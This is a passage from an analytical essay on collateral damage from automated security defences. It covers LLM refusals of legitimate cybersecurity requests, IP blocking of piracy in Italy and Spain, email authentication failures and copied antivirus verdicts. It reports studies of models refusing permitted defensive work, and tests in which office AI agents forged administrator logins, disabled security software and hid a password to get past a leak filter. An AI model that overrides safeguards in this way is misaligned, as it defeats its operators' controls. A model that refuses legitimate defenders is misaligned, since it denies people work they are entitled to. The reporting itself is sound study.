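| The same tasks with the authorisation removed | 13.7% |
| Without stated authorisation | 11.6% |

Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusals were most common for system hardening (43.8%), which means making a computer's settings more secure, and malware analysis (34.3%). The models refused none of the log-analysis requests, although the filters at Hugging Face blocked log analysis. Hugging Face's log was full of live attack material, and most of the students' logs may not have been.

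Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict the refusals. A program that used a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning scored 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used only the presence of offensive words or stated authorisation scored 0.572. The models therefore seem to have refused prompts that broadly resembled harmful ones, as defenders' questions often do, rather than applying a list of forbidden words.

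Most surprisingly, stating one's authorisation seemed to make a refusal more likely. Campbell and colleagues suggest that it may draw attention to how sensitive the request is, or that models have learned to associate such statements with attackers who lie about being researchers. Anyone can type "I am authorised", and if attackers do so more often than defenders, models would be right to treat it as evidence of an attack.

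All three models date from 2024, so the rates cannot describe the models of late 2026. Another weakness is that Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by searching the responses for phrases such as "I can't help". *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026), a study of AI agents in cybersecurity, warns that a keyword, a failed command or an early finish does not establish a refusal.

To check the phrase search, three of the researchers read 200 responses. They judged 35% to be refusals, while the search had flagged 50%. The two methods agreed on 80%, so the search wrongly flagged about 35 responses and missed about 5 refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but this is doubtful. The search flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the 200 responses were very unlikely to be a simple random sample. If half came from the flagged responses and half from the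 rest, the same error rates would mean about 100 wrongly flagged responses and about 100 missed refusals in the full set, and the true rate would still be about 12%.

The errors may be a bigger problem for the comparisons between groups. The search also counted any response containing "potentially malicious" or "could be used for" as a refusal. A helpful answer about malware could easily contain either phrase, which would inflate the refusal rates for malware analysis and offensive vocabulary. Campbell and colleagues do not give separate error rates for these groups.

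Most of the comparisons are also observational. Students who used offensive words made different requests from students who didn't, and some of their requests may have been more dangerous. The groups were also small. The published rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained offensive vocabulary and about 135 stated an authorisation. Prompts with both had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, but there can have been only about ten of them.

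Removing the authorisation comes closer to an experiment, because the task stays the same. Campbell and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the refused prompts without it, then submitted the new versions. They do not report resubmitting the original prompts. A model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so some refusals would probably have disappeared without any rewriting. In their example, the rewriting also removed a phrase about training "cyber athletes", which could have affected the answer. Pairs of prompts that differ only in the authorisation, each submitted several times, would be better evidence.

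In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), four small open-weight models refused harmless prompts more often when the prompts included a claim of authority that the models could not verify. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. This evidence from another field makes the authorisation result somewhat more credible, but it does not establish how large the effect is in security work or in bigger models.

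### Tests on 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated the competition study with current models. Existing tests are smaller or measure something else, but several found far more refusals than Campbell and colleagues did.

In *Pentest Tests*, the blogger raesene gave models six simulated penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on all six, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all six. Penetration tests involve real attack methods, so they are a harsher trial than a student's question about firewall settings. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* cites a report by Vals AI, a company that tests models, that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. *Open models, open harnesses, open security* describes a case closer to ordinary defence, in which a team asked for a security review of its own software. Fable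 5 refused, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol after mapping out possible lines of attack. The team finished the review with the open models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Other results suggest a smaller problem. Compagna (2026) tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing real vulnerabilities. The model produced working code for 59.8% of them, but secure code for only 19.0%. Filters that blocked every security-related request would have prevented this, unless the weaker model that handles blocked requests wrote much of the code. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's figure that the weaker model takes over in under 5% of sessions. But that is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security, so security specialists could still be blocked most of the time.

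Some evidence suggests that newer models can use information about authorisation when it comes from the system rather than from the user's own statement. *SudoBench* (2026) tested ten models as agents that had to refuse actions their user had no permission for. In a sample of 500 correct refusals, 71.8% cited the authorisation information the agent had been given, such as a missing permission. Another AI model classified the refusals from short extracts. Because the sample included only cases where refusing was right, it is stronger evidence that agents notice missing permission than that they would help someone who has it.

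### The dispute over the safety margin

AI providers know they refuse legitimate defenders, and do so partly on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests, to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. Because classifiers make mistakes, a wide margin catches more harmful requests that look innocent. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past the safeguards, because a minor jailbreak may unblock only requests in the margin and nothing dangerous.

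For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available. When a request is blocked, the user is told and gets an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The threshold formula can justify a margin like this. If helping an attacker does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a defender, a provider should refuse any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of coming from an attacker. Passing the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it outright does less harm to defenders, which lowers the threshold further.

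Critics question how much harm a refusal prevents. Cisco Talos points out that attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them, or strip the safety training from one that does. An episode in June 2026 supports the critics. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for everyone. Anthropic then found that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and admitted that the classifier would flag more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging.

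Blocking something that an attacker can easily get elsewhere prevents very little harm. The new classifier may still have been worthwhile, because the government lifted the controls before the end of the month and defenders got the model back. But that benefit came from satisfying the government, and it is little evidence of whether the blocked requests were dangerous.

The critics' argument is weaker where a model can do something that no freely available model can. Anthropic says it wants to block the discovery of vulnerabilities only when other widely available models could not find them. Such a block could deny attackers an advantage, at least until other models can do the same.

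Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, argues in its *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the guardrails have "escalated to friendly fire" and that the organisations most in need of help will never qualify for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that even Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* acknowledges that the company's safeguards can block legitimate defensive work and offers vetted users access without them.

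Anthropic accepted that its margin would stop harmless requests, so an ordinary refusal inside the margin is not friendly fire in the strict sense, though Moussouris uses the term more loosely. The Hugging Face refusals are harder to classify. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign uses that its classifiers are not meant to block, but concedes that the margin will catch some of them. Hugging Face did not name the providers that refused it, and a provider other than Anthropic may block different uses.

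The closest comparison is the Pacific Northwest laboratory that blocked a university and unknowingly disrupted its own scientists' project. A provider may expect to annoy some programmers without having considered that it could cut off a victim in the middle of an attack. If it never considered that, the harm to Hugging Face was friendly fire. Now that the case is well known, providers will find it harder to claim they hadn't considered the possibility next time. They can also change the margin, and Anthropic later narrowed it for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the classifier now triggers on many fewer benign requests.

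There is a further disagreement about what a filter should examine. Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about the user's intent and authorisation. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, think that stated intent is too easy to fake. They gave three leading models the same request with two different introductions, and all three refused one version and complied with the other. They propose ignoring the introduction and judging five things:

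- how much of an attack the model would be carrying out
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the task requires
- how much the answer could improve somebody's security
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

This would probably have helped Hugging Face. Its requests contained a lot of attack material, but a timeline of a past break-in is of little use for a new one, and responders often need such timelines. The approach helps a hired tester less, because the tester needs the same working attack as a criminal. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, and it blocks both until it can verify this better. Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can divide an attack into small requests that each look harmless, so a provider would also have to watch for patterns across requests.

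### Authorised agents that act like intruders

The defenders in the cases so far had permission for what they were doing, but an AI agent may have permission for its task and still do something its operator never allowed. The AI security company Irregular, where most of Linder's co-authors work, tested this in a simulated company network. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes agents with ordinary office jobs and instructions that did not mention hacking.

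One agent had to find a document on the company's internal website and was denied access. The agent supervising it would not accept this as a reason to stop, and it forged an administrator's login to get the document. Another agent had to download a file, which the security software blocked because it was malware, so the agent found an administrator's password and turned the software off. In a third test, two agents drafting a social media post hid a password in it to get past a filter meant to stop leaks.

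Irregular says it saw this behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs", but gives no number in its summary. Each test also put an obstacle in the agent's way, and in the third a malicious user had asked for the password to be included. The tests show that ordinary agents can behave like this, but they don't measure how often it happens in a real office. Irregular attributes the behaviour partly to instructions to work around errors, which companies commonly use because they help agents finish their work.

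A defender that stopped any of these agents would have been right about the behaviour, even though the agent worked for the same company. Knowing whose agent it was might still affect the choice of response. If the agent were an outside intruder, the defender should cut off all its access. If it were the company's own backup agent, the defender could block the attempt to disable the security software, revoke the stolen password and alert the operator, while letting the agent carry on with its other backups. Shutting the agent down completely would also stop the attack, but the company's files might then go without backups until someone noticed.

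## Blocking addresses that many services share

A defender can stop one agent or revoke one password only if it can distinguish that agent or password from others. Much of the blocking on the internet instead targets a server's numerical address, which thousands of unrelated websites may share.

### How one address serves thousands of sites

When somebody types a website's name, their computer looks up the matching address in a directory, the Domain Name System (DNS), and connects to the server there. The browser then sends the website's name to the server, which returns that site. This lets one server host many sites at a single address.

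Hosting firms share addresses because IPv4 addresses, the older and still common kind, are scarce and expensive. Cloudflare and similar companies also put their own servers between websites and visitors to deliver pages faster and absorb attacks. Visitors to all their customers' sites therefore connect to the same small pool of addresses. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues found in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* that fewer than 0.2% of domains have an IPv4 address to themselves and that some addresses serve millions. One of the researchers works for Cloudflare.

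Suppose 10,000 sites share an address, and a defender correctly identifies one that streams pirated football. If internet providers then drop all traffic to that address, their equipment discards each visitor's first message, before the browser has named a site. The other 9,999 sites also become unreachable through those providers. More accurate detection would not prevent this, because the defender had already identified the right site.

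### Blocking by address, name or connection

An internet provider can block a website in three main ways.

| What the provider blocks | What else it hits | Cost and weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic to an address | Every site and service at that address | Cheap, but the target can move to a new address |
| DNS lookups of a domain name | Everything that depends on that name | Cheap, but users can switch to another DNS service and the target can register a new name |
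| Only connections that request a particular name | Usually nothing else | The provider must inspect the start of every connection, and newer encryption can hide the name |

Address blocking is the crudest method, but sometimes the only practical one. The servers that feed piracy apps may not use a domain name, as the European Union Intellectual Property Office pointed out in a 2023 discussion paper. A few such servers can supply many piracy services.

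Name blocking is more precise, but a name can also have many users. In October 2024 a football rights holder requested a block on a name that Google uses to deliver files, and the block disrupted Google Drive and YouTube in Italy for hours. Names can also change owners. In *Inside a French Piracy Blocklist*, Van der Sar followed a court-ordered list of sites showing pirated tennis as it grew from 6 names to 118. Nobody had removed any names, although two now belonged to TorrentFreak, the news site he writes for.

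### Piracy Shield in Italy

Italy's Piracy Shield has been blocking illegal streams since February 2024. Under a 2023 law, rights holders enter the streams' addresses and names into a platform run by AGCOM, the communications regulator, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Rights holders must attach evidence, but neither AGCOM nor the providers assess it before the block. People may choose the targets, but the system acts like an automated defender once they submit a request.

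In its first month, Piracy Shield blocked a Cloudflare address and made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. The outage lasted about 40 hours, according to Sommese's *Disrupting the Internet in the name of copyright*. There was no formal way to request unblocking until the law changed that October. Even then, site owners had trouble making requests because AGCOM keeps the list of blocks secret.

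In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, a team led from the University of Twente, checked a copy of the list that had leaked online against lookup pages run by AGCOM and an Italian internet provider. The list contained 10,918 addresses, of which 10,766 were still blocked on 4 June 2025. The team then searched DNS records for host names (the full names of websites and other services) that relied on a blocked address or name for web pages, email or DNS. They found 7,114, excluding names that rights holders had listed themselves.

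Only 1,931 of these websites answered a web request. Judging by their front pages, the researchers classed 510 as unrelated to streaming and 617 as streaming sites. They could not classify the other 804, many of which were unused or denied access. More than half of the sites they could classify may therefore have been proper targets that nobody had reported by name. But 510 is a minimum for the number of unrelated services affected, because the DNS records were incomplete and checking front pages misses harm to email and apps.

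Address blocks caused 508 of the 510 confirmed cases, and name blocks caused two. The 508 sites depended on only 131 addresses, about 1% of those blocked. If AGCOM had released those addresses, it would have freed nearly all the sites known to be affected and kept about 99% of its address blocks.

Some blocks were correct at first and became wrong later. Hosting companies reassign addresses to new customers, and many lease them through brokers. One broker, IPXO, confirmed that 250 blocked addresses had since gone to different companies, which were paying for addresses that did not work in Italy. A Portuguese hosting company rented a blocked address from the German provider Hetzner, and 325 of its domains had trouble for 16 days in May 2024. The Portuguese company noticed only when emails to Italian customers failed, and it asked Hetzner for another address without finding out that Piracy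 Shield was the cause.

Affected domains stayed that way for about 320 days on average. Blocks that expired after the match would have prevented most of this.

Piracy Shield also blocked parts of other defences. Its blocklist included addresses of three companies that protect websites from floods of hostile traffic, so a site that moved to one of these companies during an attack could have become unreachable from Italy. The list had also included a Google address that Telecom Italia used to serve the page telling users that Piracy Shield had blocked a site. Sommese and colleagues do not explain how that address got there. Somebody may have looked up a pirate site that was already blocked, received the address of the blocking page instead, and reported it.

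AGCOM later removed the Google address, but Sommese said in 2026 that neither AGCOM nor the government had acted on the study. By October 2026 the scheme had imposed more than 121,000 domain blocks and 20,000 address blocks, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). Vitale reports in *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri* (2026) that an AGCOM commissioner used the Twente findings to dispute AGCOM's official figures.

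### Match-day blocks in Spain

In December 2024 LaLiga, Spain's top football league, and a subsidiary of the telecoms company Telefónica obtained an order from a Barcelona court. It required Spanish internet providers to block addresses linked to pirate streams of the league during matches. Blocking began in February 2025, and the next month LaLiga's president said it covered about 3,000 addresses each weekend.

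OONI, a non-profit that measures internet censorship, studied the blocks between January and June 2026 in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*. It took results from volunteers whose app tries to connect to a set of websites and compared them, hour by hour, with results from a computer in Frankfurt. It counted an address as blocked if more than 90% of attempts from a Spanish network failed while fewer than 1% of attempts from Frankfurt did. It also counted addresses for which one provider, Digi, intercepted connections and presented a false certificate, the digital document meant to prove a website's identity. OONI then looked up 9.2 million popular domains to find which used the blocked addresses.

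It found 554,507, or about 6%. During most matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains within an hour. About 90% of the affected domains were on Cloudflare, and the website builder Squarespace had 18,592 behind a single address. Amazon had over half of the blocked addresses but only 2% of the domains, because it gives many customers their own addresses. Digi's interceptions accounted for 7,334 of the 7,441 addresses but only 10,759 domains, so the other hundred or so addresses seem to have caused nearly all the damage.

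The 554,507 domains include the pirate sites that LaLiga was trying to block, but these are probably a small part of the total. In December 2026 LaLiga publicised the blocking of 2,715 pirate domains, according to ADSLZone's *La piratería no entiende de fronteras y nuestra respuesta tampoco* (2026). Even if OONI's total included ten times that many pirate domains, more than 500,000 would be unrelated to piracy. OONI identified some unrelated sites, such as those of the Australian Senate and several branches of Amnesty International, but did not check every site. It is unclear how many of the domains were in use, or how many had visitors in Spain.

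OONI started looking up the domains only on 4 May, so for earlier matches it had to assume that the domains had used the same addresses. On the other hand, volunteers tested only some of the addresses that providers may have blocked, so the total is too low. Cloudflare paid for part of the work, though OONI says it did the research independently. LaLiga has questioned the method.

The 554,507 domains in Spain and the 510 sites in Italy are not comparable because they were counted differently. The Italian sites were working websites that a researcher had looked at, all affected on one date by blocks that were still in force. A Spanish domain counted if it had used a blocked address for as little as an hour in five months, whether or not the domain worked. The closest Italian figure is the 7,114 host names, but those came from a much larger search that included obscure names and counted harm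 to email.

In Italy, about 7% of those host names were working sites unrelated to streaming. The same share of the Spanish domains would be about 40,000 sites, and the real share is probably higher because OONI's list favours popular domains. Spain therefore probably had far more victims, but each was cut off for a few hours at a time, while a typical Italian victim was cut off for most of a year.

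### The rights holders' defence

*¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* (Camiña, 2026) reports that LaLiga estimates it loses up to €700 million a year to piracy. LaLiga says it notifies technology companies before asking for a block. Its *The Committee on Economic Affairs, Trade and Digital Transformation* cites a study by the accounting firm Grant Thornton in which only 11% of these notices led to a stream being suspended. LaLiga also blames Cloudflare for placing pirates and legitimate customers at the same addresses, and calls the legitimate customers a "digital shield". Cloudflare replies, in Xataka On's *Spanish Soccer League Ordered ISPs to Block Access to Cloudflare*, that it cannot remove content it does not host. Wolters Kluwer's *Fighting online piracy in 2025* reports that AGCOM, which takes a similar view to LaLiga's, fined Cloudflare about €14.2 million for not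 blocking pirate sites within 30 minutes.

LaLiga has a point, because if nobody could block shared addresses, pirates could avoid blocking by moving to one. Speed also matters more in live sport than elsewhere, since a stream restored after the match is worth little.

But the blocks are justified only to the extent that they reduce piracy, and the evidence that they do is weak. An industry survey found that 37% of Italians used pirated material in 2025, slightly fewer than the year before. Pekic (2026), in *Italy: Anti-piracy efforts seeing success*, reports this as a sign that enforcement is working, but the survey can't show whether the drop was due to Piracy Shield or to something else, such as fear of fines. Sommese and colleagues followed 6,630 of the blocked names and found that 4,039 later pointed to at least one address not on the list. If viewers can soon find the stream again,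 L_M, the harm that the block prevents, is small.

### How far the damage was foreseen

An early warning came in 2022, when Austrian providers blocked several Cloudflare addresses under a court order and cut off thousands of unrelated sites. The EU's 2023 paper recommended leaving out addresses known to host many sites and limiting blocks to the length of the event. Spain mostly kept to the time limit but still blocked shared addresses.

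TorrentFreak's *Piracy Crisis* reports Cloudflare's accusation that LaLiga knew the danger before the first blocks. LaLiga certainly knew soon afterwards, because its *Official statement* of 15 February 2025 acknowledges that the blocks had disrupted websites across Spain. The blocks continued, and in November 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear an appeal against them, without deciding whether they were lawful, according to Van der Sar in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*.

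The match-day damage is therefore mostly accepted harm, even if LaLiga does not know in advance which sites the blocks will affect. In Italy, the October 2024 amendment allowed blocks on addresses used "predominantly" for illegal activity but did not define the word. The wording implies that legislators were willing to block some legal activity too.

Other cases are clearly friendly fire. Nobody who reported a pirate's address meant to block the next company that rented it, and the blocking of Telecom Italia's own blocking page was almost certainly a mistake. Telefónica's subsidiary had helped to obtain the order for the Spanish blocks. In November 2026 those blocks also cut off the support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's internet service, reportedly even for people on Movistar's own network.

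### Accounts, gateways and keys

The same problem arises when a defender blocks visitors instead of websites. Mobile networks can put thousands of customers behind one address. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Richter, 2026) found that under 2% of active addresses carried more than 40% of the traffic to a large content network. A defender that limits requests per address could mistake a town's phone users for a single attacker.

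Programs can share other identifiers in the same way. Several teams may run programs in one cloud account, and all of a company's AI agents may send requests through one gateway or use one API key, the code a program presents to gain access to a service. If one agent misbehaves and the service revokes the key, every agent loses access.

The threshold formula for blocking assumed that a target was either an attacker or a friend, but a shared identifier can belong to both. Suppose that n harmless users share it with a suspect and that a block does harm h to each of them. Leaving aside the harm to the suspect if it is innocent, the block is worthwhile only if:

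p × L_M > n × h

In the earlier example, isolating an attacker prevented 20 units of harm and isolating a friend caused 5. If four harmless users shared the suspect's address, blocking it would cancel out the benefit even if the defender were certain that the suspect was an attacker. With five or more, the block would do more harm than good however accurate the detector was.

A defender should estimate how many others use an identifier before blocking it, and check again later in case it now belongs to someone else. It should also block the narrowest identifier that will stop the attack. A cloud provider might suspend one virtual machine instead of a whole account. A company can give each agent its own key, and a gateway operator may be able to tell which user sent the hostile traffic.

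Narrow blocks are easier to evade. An attacker who has taken over an account and can create new keys will replace each one the defender revokes. The defender may then have to suspend the whole account temporarily, even though this will also stop harmless agents.

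## Spam filters, shared blocklists and forged evidence

A spam filter can be more selective than an address block because it judges each message separately. It relies heavily on outside evidence to do so, such as a policy the sender's provider has published or a blocklist another company maintains. If that evidence is wrong, the filter can filter out a legitimate message, and attackers can forge some of the evidence.

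### One email through a filter

Suppose a bakery emails an invoice to a customer. The customer's email provider first checks whether the message comes from the bakery's domain, the part of its email address after the @ sign. Under a standard called SPF, the bakery publishes a list of the servers that send its mail, and the provider checks that the message came from one of them. Under another, called DKIM, the bakery's server adds a cryptographic signature, which the provider checks against a key the bakery has published.

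A criminal could pass both checks with their own domain and still put the bakery's address on the "From" line that the customer sees. Another standard, DMARC, is meant to prevent this by requiring the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one on the From line. It also lets the bakery publish a policy on whether providers should quarantine messages that fail, reject them, or give them no special treatment.

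According to Herr and Levine's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (2026), the current version of the standard, a DMARC pass means only that the domain's owner authorised the use of its name. Spammers can register a domain and set up authentication correctly, so the provider next checks the sender's reputation. M3AAWG's *Sender Best Common Practices* (2026), guidance from an industry group that fights email abuse, explains that authentication lets receivers base decisions on a domain's mailing history. A new bakery has no mailing history, and it may share a mail server with a spammer.

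The filter then scores the content. Suppose it quarantines a message at 5 points and rejects it at 10. A request for payment might score 2 points, an attachment 1, and a link to a recently registered website 3. If the bakery has just set up an online payment page, its invoice has all three, so it scores 6 and goes into quarantine.

Quarantining a legitimate message can do more harm than rejecting it. When a provider rejects a bakery's message to a customer, the sending server normally reports the failure, and the bakery can telephone the customer. If the provider quarantines the message instead, the bakery thinks it has arrived, and the customer may never look for it.

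In February 2026, a faulty rule in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, quarantined legitimate messages for seven and a half days. Microsoft had updated the rule, which concerned links, to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing (mail that tricks people into giving away passwords or money), according to its *EX1227432* (2026). The rule wrongly flagged thousands of web addresses and also stopped people from opening links in Teams, Microsoft's chat service, according to *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026).

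Microsoft eventually released the messages, but an invoice or a job offer may be of little use if it arrives a week late. The company's notice refers only to "some users", so the number of lost or delayed messages is unknown. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* lists similar incidents, including one in May 2025 when a machine-learning model marked mail from Gmail as spam. Because so many organisations use the same filter, one bad rule can affect all of them at once.

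### The mailing-list failure of April 2014

The Microsoft case involved one company's faulty rule, but in April 2014 several systems, each following its own rules, together removed innocent people from mailing lists.

A mailing list forwards a message from one subscriber to all the others. It usually puts its own address on the envelope, the part of an email that tells servers where to report failed deliveries. SPF then checks the list's domain, which doesn't match the author's domain on the From line. Many lists also add a tag to the subject or a footer to the text, which breaks the author's DKIM signature. A genuine message can therefore fail DMARC after passing through a list.

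This mattered little while large email services did not ask receivers to treat failing messages differently. Over the first weekend of April 2014, Yahoo began asking receivers to reject them. John Levine, an email expert who later co-edited the current standard, described the result in a blog post, *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list*. A member of his church's mailing list posted from her Yahoo account, and Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself rejected the copies that the list sent to their users.

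Mailing list software normally removes addresses that keep rejecting mail, since they are probably dead. It could not distinguish rejections caused by Yahoo's policy, so it counted each one against the recipient. If a list removed addresses after five failures, five posts from Yahoo users would remove every subscriber whose provider enforced the policy. Haisley (2014), an administrator, reported that one list had dropped subscribers at Hotmail, Comcast, AT&T and other providers within about a week. *Executive summary of DMARC issues*, from a discussion among list administrators, says they knew of no hosts that could distinguish these rejections from other delivery failures.

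Subscribers could lose their subscription without having sent anything if their provider enforced Yahoo's policy. Those whose providers ignored the policy kept receiving the list.

Levine understood that criminals were sending Yahoo users mail forged to look like it came from Yahoo's administrators. He thought Yahoo could have blocked such mail on its own servers without asking every other provider to reject it too. That would have done much less damage to mailing lists, though it would not have protected people at other providers from forged Yahoo mail.

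Not all of this seems unintended. Virus Bulletin's *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists* (2014) notes that Yahoo was one of the companies that set up DMARC in 2012, and engineers had argued about the mailing-list problem at length. Some had wrongly expected providers to recognise well-run lists and let their mail through. In a statement quoted in a network operators' discussion that included Laszlo (2014), Yahoo said about 30,000 sending services were affected and called the necessary changes "not terribly difficult to implement". From then on, Yahoo was accepting the harm of lost messages. The removal of other providers' users from lists may have been friendly fire at first, if Yahoo had not considered how list software would react.

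### Fixes for mailing lists

Some administrators stopped Yahoo users from posting freely. Simes (2014) reports in *Yahoo DMARC breakage* that he put every Yahoo address on his lists under moderation. This protected the other subscribers but penalized Yahoo's users, who had not chosen Yahoo's DMARC policy either.

Levine also changed his software to replace Yahoo addresses on the From line with "Address redacted", so that DMARC no longer applied Yahoo's policy. Rewriting the From line became the usual solution. Royce (2019) explained in *Mailing List Behaviour Change* that Mailman, a widely used list program, later let administrators choose whether to rewrite, wrap, hold or reject such messages. But rewriting hides the author's real address, and it works by removing the information that DMARC is meant to protect.

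In 2019 engineers finalised a more ambitious solution, the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC). Each server that handles a message records whether the message passed the checks on arrival, and signs that record. A mailing list that added a footer to a message could still confirm that the message had come from Yahoo.

But a spammer can also sign a false record, so the recipient's provider still has to decide whether to trust the server that signed it. Nobody managed to build a reputation system covering the many, changing forwarding servers, so providers kept lists of a few they trusted. ARC also did not record what a server had changed. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, April 2026) summed up the experience as "signatures are not trust" and proposed abandoning ARC.

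DKIM2, the proposed successor to DKIM, has servers add further signatures as a message travels. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) was still a draft on 1 November 2026.

*IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026) announced a new version of the standard on 20 May. The new version forbids email providers to reject a message solely because the owner of the sender's domain has requested rejection. A provider with no other evidence should quarantine the message instead. Domain owners whose users may post to mailing lists should not request rejection. Those who still want to should first only monitor failures for at least a month, then request quarantine for an equally long period.

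Herr and Levine, who edited the new text, write that few providers do anything to protect forwarded mail and that the text is unlikely to change that. List operators therefore still rewrite From addresses, and even this can fail. In July 2025, a company that hosts lists reported on its help page *DMARC and listserves* (2025) that Hotmail was rejecting a message under AT&T's name even though the From address was now the host's own. This is only the host's interpretation of Hotmail's error message.

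### When ten lists hold one piece of evidence

A provider may consult several blocklists and act when they agree, rather than rely on a single policy or rule. Like agreement between detectors that make the same mistakes, this agreement means little if the lists' operators copied entries from one another.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 addresses belongs to an attacker, and each blocklist contains half of the attackers' addresses and 1% of the harmless ones. An address that appears on one list has about a 0.5% chance of being an attacker's. If it appears on three independent lists, the chance rises to 93%, and if it appears on ten, it is almost certain to be an attacker's. But if nine of the ten lists are copies of the tenth, the chance is still about 0.5%.

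Copying also makes a mistake harder to correct. The original list's operators may remove an address while the copies keep it, and a list that checks its entries against the others may then keep the address because the copies still include it.

VirusTotal runs a file through many companies' antivirus scanners and shares the results with those companies. The antivirus company Kaspersky described a well-known demonstration involving the service in *On the way to better testing*, published on its website Securelist. Kaspersky made 20 harmless files, programmed its own product to flag ten of them as malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. After ten days, other companies' products were flagging all ten, with up to 14 companies flagging the same file.

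KrebsOnSecurity (2015) wrongly credits the ten files to a German computer magazine, which had run a separate, earlier test with one file. More than 20 scanners flagged that file some months later. The figure of 14 is a maximum. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), published by ESET, a competitor of Kaspersky, several companies flagged only one or two of the files, and one labelled them "suspicious".

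Kaspersky conceded that other products had probably flagged some files because of their own overcautious rules, not by copying. The ten files that Kaspersky had not flagged could have served as a comparison, but the company did not report how many of them other products flagged. In a similar test, Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told it that they were clean. KrebsOnSecurity reports that seven products flagged the files almost immediately and that half of the products flagged them a week later. Since Dr.Web had never flagged the files itself, the first seven may have made the same mistake independently, but the later increase looks more like copying.

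Product tests gave companies a reason to copy each other's verdicts. Testers often had too many files to examine individually, so they treated a file as malicious if several scanners flagged it. If those scanners were wrong, a product that correctly left the file alone lost marks for missing a threat. Copying also saved work at a time when laboratories received tens of thousands of files a day. Kaspersky, which admitted that other scanners sometimes influenced its own results, said their findings were a useful starting point for analysis. Copying caused problems when a company treated another's verdict as its own finding.

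### Planted files and the allegations against Kaspersky

If defenders copy verdicts, an attacker who can fool one of them may be able to fool many. In August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly working for more than ten years to make rival products flag harmless files, most actively between 2009 and 2013. They said staff altered copies of common files to look infected and submitted them anonymously, hoping that rivals would then flag the originals too.

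Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign and said it had been a victim itself in November 2012, when somebody tricked its product into flagging files from the gaming service Steam and two internet companies. In *Kaspersky accused of creating fake malware to trip up competitors*, the company described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment that it had made public. The head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, doubted the allegations.

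The evidence that somebody planted such files is much better. In March 2013, Microsoft customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined part of their printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, took about six hours to find the cause. Someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the printer file, and Microsoft had correctly classified that copy as malicious. Its program then flagged the original because the two were so similar. His team later found thousands of harmless files that someone had altered in the same way. AVG, another antivirus company, had received waves of bad samples for about four years.

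Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case, and nobody has publicly identified who was responsible. Whoever planted the file, it was friendly fire for Microsoft's customers, because a program meant to protect their computers had disabled their printers.

### Forged attacks from Tor relays

In October 2024, somebody used forged evidence against Tor, a network that hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through volunteers' servers, called relays. The attacker sent connection requests to other people's computers with a relay's address as the sender, which did not require breaking into any relay.

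A computer can write any sender address on the data it transmits. Networks have been advised since 1998 to stop customers from using addresses that do not belong to them, but some still do not. Attackers sent data under a relay's address, so the relay appeared to be attacking the computer that received it. If that computer ran software that reported attacks automatically, the software sent a complaint to the company hosting the relay, which might shut the relay down.

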